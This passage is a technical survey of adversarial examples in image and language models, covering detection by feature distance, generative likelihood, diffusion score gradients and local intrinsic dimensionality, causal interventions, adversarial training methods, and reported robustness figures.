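The weights depend on which attack supplies the training examples. When Lee and colleagues trained the detectors only on a single-step attack, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was still 93.90% against Carlini–Wagner, but fell from 91.57% to 78.06% against DeepFool. On another architecture, the density-and-confidence detector's AUC against an iterative attack fell from 96.80% to 3.10%, so it nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than natural ones. This is probably because a single-step attack often leaves the network with low confidence, while an iterative attack produces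 very high confidence. A detector trained on the single-step attack therefore learns to treat high confidence as a sign of normality.

Distances in feature space also depend on the network that computes the features. In the three-dimensional example with score $x_1+20x_3$, the attacked input $(1,0,-0.1)$ and the natural input $(-1,0,0)$ both have a score of −1. If the score is the only feature, neither kernel density nor Mahalanobis distance can separate the two, although the attacked input lies 0.1 from the plane of natural data.

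### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model can assess an image without using the classifier at all. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The likelihood of an image is the product of these predictions,

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

They trained the model only on natural images and ranked each new image's likelihood among those of the $N$ training images. If $T$ training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. With 50,000 training images, an image that ranks above only 499 of them gets a p-value of about 0.01.

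Adversarial perturbations of up to eight steps on the 255-step scale systematically lowered the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images. Natural test images had nearly uniform p-values, as expected. Song and colleagues conclude that most adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability, where a classifier has had too few training images. But random noise also lowered the likelihood without causing the same errors, so low likelihood isn't enough to explain a misclassification. A large fall in an image's likelihood can also come from a small change per value. If encoding each of the 3,072 values takes just 0.01 bits more, the likelihood of the whole image falls by a factor of nearly two billion.

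Likelihood-based detectors assume that foreign data should receive lower likelihoods (*EigenScore*, 2025). In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that likelihood is the best possible detector if foreign data are uniformly distributed. This is because the best test compares an input's density under the natural and foreign distributions, and a uniform foreign density is the same for every input. Attacked images are far from uniformly distributed, since each lies very close to a natural photograph. Järve and colleagues also note that earlier work often found that likelihood failed in practice.

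Even a perfect generative model of natural data can give foreign data higher likelihoods. In the earlier example of 3,072 independent standard normal variables, nearly every natural draw has a density of about $e^{-1536}$ times the peak. Foreign data with half the spread lie closer to the centre, where the density of the natural distribution is about $e^{-384}$ times the peak. The model would therefore give practically every foreign input a higher likelihood than every natural one, and the test used by Song and colleagues would give the foreign inputs p-values close to 1.

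For text, perplexity serves the same purpose. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives to successive words, so three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. A string of unrelated characters has a very high perplexity, which makes it easy to flag. But replacing a word with a common synonym, or writing the whole attack in fluent sentences, produces text with ordinary perplexity. Features can sometimes be used to detect attacks that perplexity misses. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a language model's internal features and reports that it clearly separates one family of adversarial prompts from ordinary prompts, including ordinary harmful ones.

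### The gradient of the density

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide another measure. They estimate $\nabla\log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the density of natural images after adding noise at level $t$. This gradient points towards more probable images, and its length is usually greater for attacked images than for natural ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 200 ImageNet images and found that the lengths for natural and attacked images overlapped considerably at every noise level. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) also reports that the length at a single noise level is too sensitive to that level to separate the two kinds of image completely.

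Zhang and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many noise levels. Their expected perturbation score is

$$S(x)=\mathbb E_{t\sim U(0,T)}\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is a copy of $x$ with noise at level $t$. They then compute the MMD between $S(x)$ for the one image under test and the same quantity for a set of natural images. With a Gaussian kernel, only one term of this MMD varies from one test image to another, namely the average similarity between its $S(x)$ and the natural ones. The method is therefore another form of kernel density, with density gradients in place of the classifier's features. Zhang and colleagues report that their version, which uses a trained kernel, outperformed existing detectors against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

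Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. It assumes that natural images are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, and shows that an attack shifts the mean of $S(x)$. But that shift may be too small to notice in one image. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of 0.25. The squared distance of a natural image from the mean is then about 192, give or take 5, and an attack that changes every value by 8/255 adds only about 3. In practice, the method probably works because natural images vary little in some directions, which the theorem's assumption of equal variance rules out. The gradient of a normal density divides each displacement by the variance, so it greatly magnifies movement in those directions.

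The measure also requires accurate gradients for attacked images, which were not in the diffusion model's training data. *Geometry over Density* (2026) warns that the learned gradient is unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. Adding noise should reduce this problem because noisy copies of an attacked image resemble noisy natural images, but that resemblance also makes the attack harder to detect.

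### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, applies the neighbour-counting estimate of intrinsic dimension to a single point. If $F(r)$ is the share of the data within $r$ of a point, the LID at that radius is $rF'(r)/F(r)$, which equals $m$ when $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, as it is on a surface of dimension $m$. The theoretical LID of the point is the limit as $r$ goes to zero. In practice, researchers estimate it from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

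$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms of each distance divided by the largest are −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, so the estimate is 1/0.69, or about 1.44. Neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 would give an estimate of about 7.1, because the estimate rises as the distances become more similar.

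*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) claims that adversarial inputs have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than natural ones. Ma, Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can change every coordinate, moving the input off the manifold and into a region with many more dimensions. Its nearest neighbours are then likely to come from the manifolds of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one manifold.

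LID can also rise for the simpler reason that the input has moved away from the data. Suppose the neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 lie on a flat surface, and the input moves 4 units away from the surface at a right angle. The distances become 4.12, 4.47 and 5.66, and the estimate rises from 1.44 to 5.4, although the natural data have not changed. A move of 0.1 raises it only to 1.45. LID is not a measure of distance, since neighbours at 10, 20 and 40 also give 1.44. It rises substantially only if the input moves far compared with the spacing of the data.

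Ma and colleagues estimated the LID at every layer of a network, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 natural images. They then trained a logistic regression on the estimates for natural, noisy and attacked images. The table compares its AUC on CIFAR-10 with the results they got with Feinman and colleagues' two measures.

| Attack | Density | Density and uncertainty | LID |
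|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 64.92% | 70.40% | 82.38% |
| Iterative, stops at the first error | 68.38% | 81.33% | 82.51% |
| Iterative, continues past the boundary | 98.70% | 98.90% | 99.78% |
| Changes to a few selected pixels | 85.77% | 88.91% | 95.87% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.35% | 93.77% | 98.94% |

LID also did best against every attack on MNIST and SVHN. A detector trained only on the single-step attack reached 93.32% against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. However, when Lee and colleagues tested LID against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 with two larger architectures, its AUCs were only 80% and 82%.

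The layer-by-layer results weaken the link between LID and the data manifold. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate attacked images from the others only in the fully connected layers near the end, and most clearly in the final class probabilities. Small perturbations, such as the move of 0.1, probably barely change the distances between images in pixel space. At the last layer, noisy images had almost the same LID as natural ones, even though noise also moves images off the manifold. LID therefore seems to detect a change in the network's response more than a departure from the manifold.

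### Confidence and transfer

Ma and colleagues ran their attacks with default settings. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed all the others. At the default of 0, the attack produces images that only just cross the decision boundary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, raised the confidence in steps to 40 and trained a new LID detector at each level on images from the same attack at that level. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 89% at 0 to 65% at 10 and 40% at 40. A detector trained on a mixture of all five confidence levels caught less than 45% of the adversarial images at every level.

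One possible explanation is that a more confident attack moves the features further into the region of the wrong class, where they have natural neighbours on all sides. But Ma and colleagues found it easiest to detect the iterative attack that continued far past the boundary. Perhaps that attack overshot the region that natural images occupy, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

They also tested the detector on examples made on a different network, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged between 1% and 23% of them. The lowest figure is weak evidence against LID, because at zero confidence the target network still classified 96% of the Carlini–Wagner images correctly, so most were not adversarial examples for that network. The MNIST results are stronger evidence, because EAD, an attack that favours changes to fewer pixels, fooled the target network on 98% of images at the highest confidence, and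 the detector flagged only 31%.

A detector can also succeed without really measuring distance from natural data. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on 51 image statistics, 50 of which describe frequencies, gradients, edges and texture. The classifiers were 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the attacks used in training and 86.17% to 99.6% accurate on others. Such a detector may just recognise the fine marks that common attacks leave in pixels.

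### Vision-language models

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and the average distance to the nearest neighbours to models that match images with text, which turn each image into a feature vector, or embedding. Their theory assumes that natural embeddings lie close to a manifold, vary much more in some directions than in others, and are approximately normal within a small neighbourhood. They confirmed the uneven variation in several models. They also offered a proof that an attacked embedding, if it is far enough from the manifold, is farther on average from random natural embeddings than a natural one is.

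This can't be true of every pair of embeddings. If natural embeddings are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, an embedding at one end is on average 1 unit from the others. An attacked embedding 0.1 units above the middle is on average only about 0.52 units from them, even though it is off the line. The conclusion therefore needs a further condition on where the attack moves each embedding.

In a CLIP model, attacked embeddings had more of their squared length in directions in which natural embeddings vary little. Reconstructions from the ten directions in which natural embeddings vary most were also less accurate for attacked embeddings than for natural ones. Both results fit the off-manifold view, but the attacks also changed the embeddings along the high-variance directions. The natural and attacked distributions differed most along these directions, especially the first 20.

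The table gives the AUC of each measure on ImageNet. ALBEF, unlike CLIP, has an additional network that combines image and text features. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and calibrated the detectors on examples of the same attack.

| Model and target of the attack | LID | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image features | 99.31% | 99.65% | 96.62% | 98.72% |
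| ALBEF, image features | 91.85% | 98.60% | 99.94% | 96.78% |
| ALBEF, combined features | 78.77% | 51.92% | 81.41% | 66.83% |

In the last row, the attack targets the combined features, but every measure except LID uses only the image encoder's output. Nearest-neighbour distance then does little better than guessing. For TCL, a similar model, the AUC of nearest-neighbour distance under this attack was 33% to 34% on two collections of captioned photographs, so attacked images were usually closer to their natural neighbours than natural images were. An attack can thus change one set of features enough to mislead the model while leaving the image in an ordinary position among another set of features.

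Several measures also became much less effective when attackers took them into account while optimising inputs. These include kernel density, a diffusion-based detector that Zhou and colleagues discuss, and nearest-neighbour distance on CLIP. The AUC of the CLIP measure on those captioned photographs fell from nearly 100% to between 60% and 74%.

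## Whether changing the supposed cause changes robustness

A detector may tell attacked images from natural ones by a feature that accompanies the errors but doesn't cause them, such as pixel values that are all even.

In an intervention, researchers change the supposed cause, keep everything else as constant as possible, and measure robustness again. Replacing the coefficient of 20 with 0 in the score $x_1+20x_3$ is a clean intervention, but this is rarely possible in real networks. Adversarial training, for example, changes several properties of a network at once, which is why the comparison of 18 networks could not single out dimension. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* adds that a test should make the problem worse as well as ease it, to check that robustness also falls. Research on defences often omits this check.

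Two earlier experiments changed a supposed cause of adversarial examples and tested the effect on robustness. Starting with smaller weights made attacks off the data subspace harder. On-manifold training by Stutz and colleagues corrected on-manifold errors but did little against ordinary attacks.

### Unused input dimensions

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the gap between the number of input values and the intrinsic dimension of the data. Using three estimators, they put CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension between 9 and 32, while each image has 3,072 input values.

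In their model, natural data form clusters in $d$ dimensions, and each cluster has one label. An observed input from cluster $r$ has $D$ dimensions:

$$\tilde x = Mx+\zeta^{(r)}+\omega .$$

Here $M$ places the signal $x$ in the larger space without changing any distances, $\zeta^{(r)}$ is a random shift common to the whole cluster, and $\omega$ is noise. Haldar and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer after training has converged. By a known theorem, each neuron's weights are then a weighted sum of training inputs, so they include parts of the shifts that lie outside the $d$ signal dimensions. The network still classifies new natural inputs correctly, but an attacker can change the input components that these extra weights multiply. They prove that the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks as the gap $D-d$ grows, and that in the ∞-norm it tends to zero.

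A linear score shows why. Suppose 26 signal coordinates are 1 for the positive class, and $g$ extra coordinates each have size $3/\sqrt g$, so their squares add up to 9. If the weights equal these values, a positive input scores 26 + 9 = 35. Changing every extra coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction lowers the score by $3\sqrt g\,\epsilon$. An attacker can therefore bring the score to 0 with $\epsilon=0.21$ when there are 3,046 extra coordinates, and with $\epsilon=0.021$ when there are 100 times as many.

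Every point in a cluster has the same shift, so the shift helps predict the label. The extra weights therefore respond to a faint but real pattern, much like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. In the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, natural data have no component in the extra directions. Haldar and colleagues point out that complete training would remove the leftover weights in that setting, whereas the weights in their own model remain regardless of their initial values.

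If unused dimensions cause adversarial examples, removing those dimensions should make networks more robust. But reducing the dimension with principal components has not had the expected effect, as the team acknowledged in its next paper.

### Directions that training learns slowly

*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes that ordinary training stops too early. It redefines on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot and off-manifold directions as those in which they vary little. An earlier version, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), illustrates the idea with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Telling those insects from hummingbirds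 requires a less variable feature, the beak.

Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions. The loss is most sharply curved along weights that multiply large inputs, and too long a step there makes training diverge. This limits the step size in every other direction, a problem called ill-conditioning.

In the earlier variant, $x_1$ is 1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of inputs, while $x_3$ is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. The average squares of the two coordinates are 1 and 0.0001. If the loss is quadratic with these curvatures and the step size is 0.5, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weight on $x_1$ by $1-0.5\times1$, or 0.5, and the remaining error in the weight on $x_3$ by $1-0.5\times0.0001$, or 0.99995. Halving the error takes one step for the weight on $x_1$ and nearly 14,000 steps for the weight on $x_3$.

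For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of gradient descent steps needed in the low-variance directions grows with $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$, the ratio of the two variances. The loss can become small much sooner, because the high-variance directions are enough to classify most inputs correctly. However, they measure variance within each class, and the curvature also depends on the distance between the classes, so learning in a low-variance direction is slow only if the classes are also close together in that direction. For example, a beak coded as 1 for every bird and −1 for every insect has no variance within either class, but gradient descent would learn it quickly.

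Training further on $x_3$ does not always improve robustness, either. With the score $x_1+c\,x_3$, $c=110$ classifies every natural input correctly. If further training raises $c$ to 1,000, the distance to the boundary grows from 0.0009 to 0.009 for the 20% of inputs on which $x_1$ is misleading, but shrinks from 0.019 to 0.011 for the other 80%. Robust accuracy therefore rises from 80% to 100% at a 2-norm budget of 0.005 but falls from 80% to zero at 0.015. Ilyas and colleagues would attribute the vulnerability to reliance on $x_3$, while Haldar and colleagues would attribute it to incomplete learning of $x_3$. Which explanation is right depends on how far apart the classes are in the faint directions, compared with the attacker's budget.

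Second-order methods remove the delay by dividing the step in each direction by the curvature in that direction. Haldar and colleagues used KFAC, which approximates a second-order method with less computation, together with Adam, a standard first-order method. They trained convolutional networks on natural images only, for far longer than usual, and attacked them throughout training. The table gives approximate results.

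| Collection | Training | ∞-norm budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam and KFAC, up to 1,000 passes through the data | 0.3 | 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adam and KFAC, up to 1,000 passes | 0.3 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam, up to 4,000 passes | 8/255 | 60% |

For comparison, Mądry and colleagues reported 3.5% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network at the same budget. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes, but robustness kept rising long afterwards, and rose faster with KFAC. (The team had only one GPU and did not run KFAC on CIFAR-10.)

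Networks with batch normalization showed no such gain. Haldar and colleagues' explanation is that training without batch normalization tends towards the largest possible margin, while training with it tends towards equal margins for all training inputs. Most standard image networks use batch normalization, so their lack of robustness does not contradict the other results.

The attack is the weak point of these experiments. Haldar and colleagues used only projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the loss. Very long training makes a network's scores grow, and once the right class leads by enough, the gradient can become too small for a computer to represent. The attack then fails even if an adversarial example is nearby. AutoAttack often finds errors that a single attack misses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network resisted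 a 50-step gradient attack 51.31% of the time but AutoAttack only 42.43% of the time. If the 60% in the table survived AutoAttack, ordinary training would do better than the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which reaches 44.04%. The gain is promising but uncertain until someone runs that test. Kindermans and Staats note that earlier defences based on the off-manifold view have a poor record.

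The theory also suggests why adversarial training works. Attacked inputs raise the variance of the training data in directions where natural data hardly vary, so gradient descent learns those directions sooner.

### Adversarial training at chosen layers

An experimenter can also choose where in the network to apply the perturbations. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, start from the observation that adversarial training makes image classifiers much more robust but less accurate. It makes encoder language models such as BERT, which turn text into features for tasks like classification, only slightly more robust, with almost no loss of accuracy. An earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024), reports typical robustness gains of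 about 40% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on a collection of news stories.

They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's outputs and divided it by the number of outputs. From the first layers to the last, this ratio fell in two encoder models and rose in three image networks and three decoder models, which generate text. They also measured how much of an attacked input's representation lies outside the directions in which natural representations vary most. That part was usually larger where the ratio was lower. They conclude that attacks on the first layer are mostly off-manifold in image and decoder models and more on-manifold in encoders, and that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness while training on on-manifold examples improves accuracy.

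Some of this link follows from geometry alone, since random noise would also lie mostly outside the few dimensions that the data occupy.

SMAAT applies adversarial training at the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension. For encoders, this was always the last layer. The table gives the reported gains in robustness.

| Encoder | News topics | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.6% | 15.7% | 28.8% |
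| RoBERTa | 6.0% | 5.8% | 19.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered text stayed about the same. A safety filter trained this way recognised 97% to 100% of the harmful prompts produced by one automated attack. Training was also cheaper, because the attack no longer had to run through the whole network. (The earlier version puts the GPU time at 25–33% of the usual amount, whereas the published abstract reports a cut of 25–33%.)

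The gains fit the proposed explanation, but the last layer differs from the first in more than its intrinsic dimension. For example, it is closer to the output, and perturbing it can represent changes that no small perturbation of the input would produce. Experiments on image and decoder models can't separate these factors, because the lowest-dimensional layer in those models is the first, where SMAAT is the same as standard adversarial training. A better test would compare layers at similar depths with different intrinsic dimensions.

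### Keeping the training examples near the manifold

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, recommend nearly the opposite. They study collections in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. With so few images of the rare classes, they argue, adversarial training wastes effort on regions that no natural image supports. Their attack therefore pays a penalty for leaving the manifold:

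$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\Big[L(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,d_y\big(\phi(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ gives the network's features, and $d_y$ is the squared distance from those features to the nearest output of a small generator trained on natural features of class $y$. A second component spreads the classes' weight vectors evenly in feature space. The table shows the effect of each component under AutoAttack on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100.

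| Training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 56.1% | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| With manifold penalty | 56.3% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| With evenly spread classes | 56.5% | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| Full method | 62.3% | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The manifold penalty alone adds 1.7 points overall and 3.7 for rare classes. The full method adds 8.7 points overall, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Xian and colleagues also list their modified attack search as part of the full method, so the two components may not account for all of the difference.

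They also offer a theorem that the penalised risk bounds the ordinary adversarial risk, up to a term that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. This can't hold in general. In the three-dimensional example, a heavy penalty keeps the search on the plane of natural data, where the classifier makes no errors, but an attacker who ignores the penalty still succeeds.

Together with those of Altinisik and colleagues, these experiments show that "train on off-manifold examples" is too simple a rule. The two teams used different data and defined the manifold in different layers, and neither reversed its own intervention, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

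### Several factors compared

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, presented at the pattern recognition conference ICPR, tests six hypotheses with similar methods. It uses a weak attack, a single gradient step, so that differences between networks remain visible.

| Supposed cause | Intervention | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Large linear weights | Stronger penalties on weights, MNIST | No consistent change in accuracy; lower confidence |
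| Class probabilities must add up to 1 | Independent probability for each class, MNIST | Higher accuracy at budgets below 0.1, lower above; lower confidence |
| Both together | Final layer that compares features with learned patterns | Higher accuracy under strong attacks; lower confidence |
| Hard training images | Removal of CIFAR-10 images that ten small networks all misclassified | Higher accuracy |
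| Too many classes | Two to ten MNIST digits | Lower accuracy with more classes |
| Classes too close together | Three collections with different spacing | Higher accuracy with wider spacing |

Two of the designs had useful controls. In the test of hard images, another network was trained with the same number of randomly chosen images removed instead. In the test of the number of classes, the team repeated the experiment with the training set fixed at 10,000 images in total.

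Only the test of class spacing varies the supposed cause in both directions from a normal case, which was 11 ImageNet classes. For closer classes, the team applied ten photo-editing styles to the same pictures, and the network had to tell apart the originals and the ten edited versions. For more widely spaced classes, the team used random static in 11 bands of brightness. Robustness rose and fell with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them, and letting the bands overlap reduced robustness.

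However, these tasks also differ in what a network has to learn. A network can identify a band from average brightness alone, and an attacker would have to shift that average by about 12 steps out of 255 to reach the next band. Editing styles depend on subtle changes of colour and contrast. Each class also had only 50 test images. The team concludes that geometry is the more direct cause and that the rules for computing probabilities mainly inflate confidence. The second claim has better support, because confidence fell in all three relevant tests.

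### Vulnerability before training

A theorem about untrained networks seems to show that adversarial examples don't depend on the data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) considers a convolutional network that has two possible answers and normally distributed random weights, as at the start of training. For any fixed input with values no larger than 1, a single gradient step from that input changes the network's answer with probability at least 95%. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step has a length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values.

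"Most" therefore refers to random draws of the weights for a given architecture and input, not to the trained networks that people use. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers, a width that does not increase too much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU.

A random linear score shows where the distance comes from. If $w$ has length 1 and a random direction, $w\cdot x$ is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, and moving $x$ that far along $w$ brings the score to zero. For a CIFAR-10-sized input of length 55, this distance is about 1. The proof for deep networks has the same structure:

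1. With high probability, the output at $x$ is no larger than some constant $a$.
2. The gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$.
4. Following the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to reverse its sign.

This sensitivity does not come from training data, because the network has not been trained. But an untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so reversing one does not turn a correct classification into an error. Training can also remove much of the sensitivity, since robust networks start from random weights too. The theorem does not show how much of it remains after ordinary training. Melamed and colleagues describe one way it could remain, through weights in directions in which the data do not vary. Explanations based on data may therefore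 need to account for why training fails to remove the sensitivity, as well as how training might create it.

### The best robust accuracy so far

Larger networks and more training images have improved robustness on CIFAR-10 the most. As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench that had held up under every known attack was 73.71%, at a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached it with a network whose adversarial training included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that network first. Bunzel's tally gives a higher figure, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, which modifies the same network's features, but an attack adapted to the modification lowers it to 73.10%.

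*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure of 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images. The leaderboard does not include this result.

They also varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the rest of the training the same. A smaller network's accuracy against a 40-step gradient attack was 56.85% when it was trained only on the original images and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were synthetic. This supports the view that robust networks fail partly because they are trained on too few images. But accuracy on unaltered images rose by almost the same amount, from 77.16% to 94.40%, so the gap between the two stayed at about 20 points.
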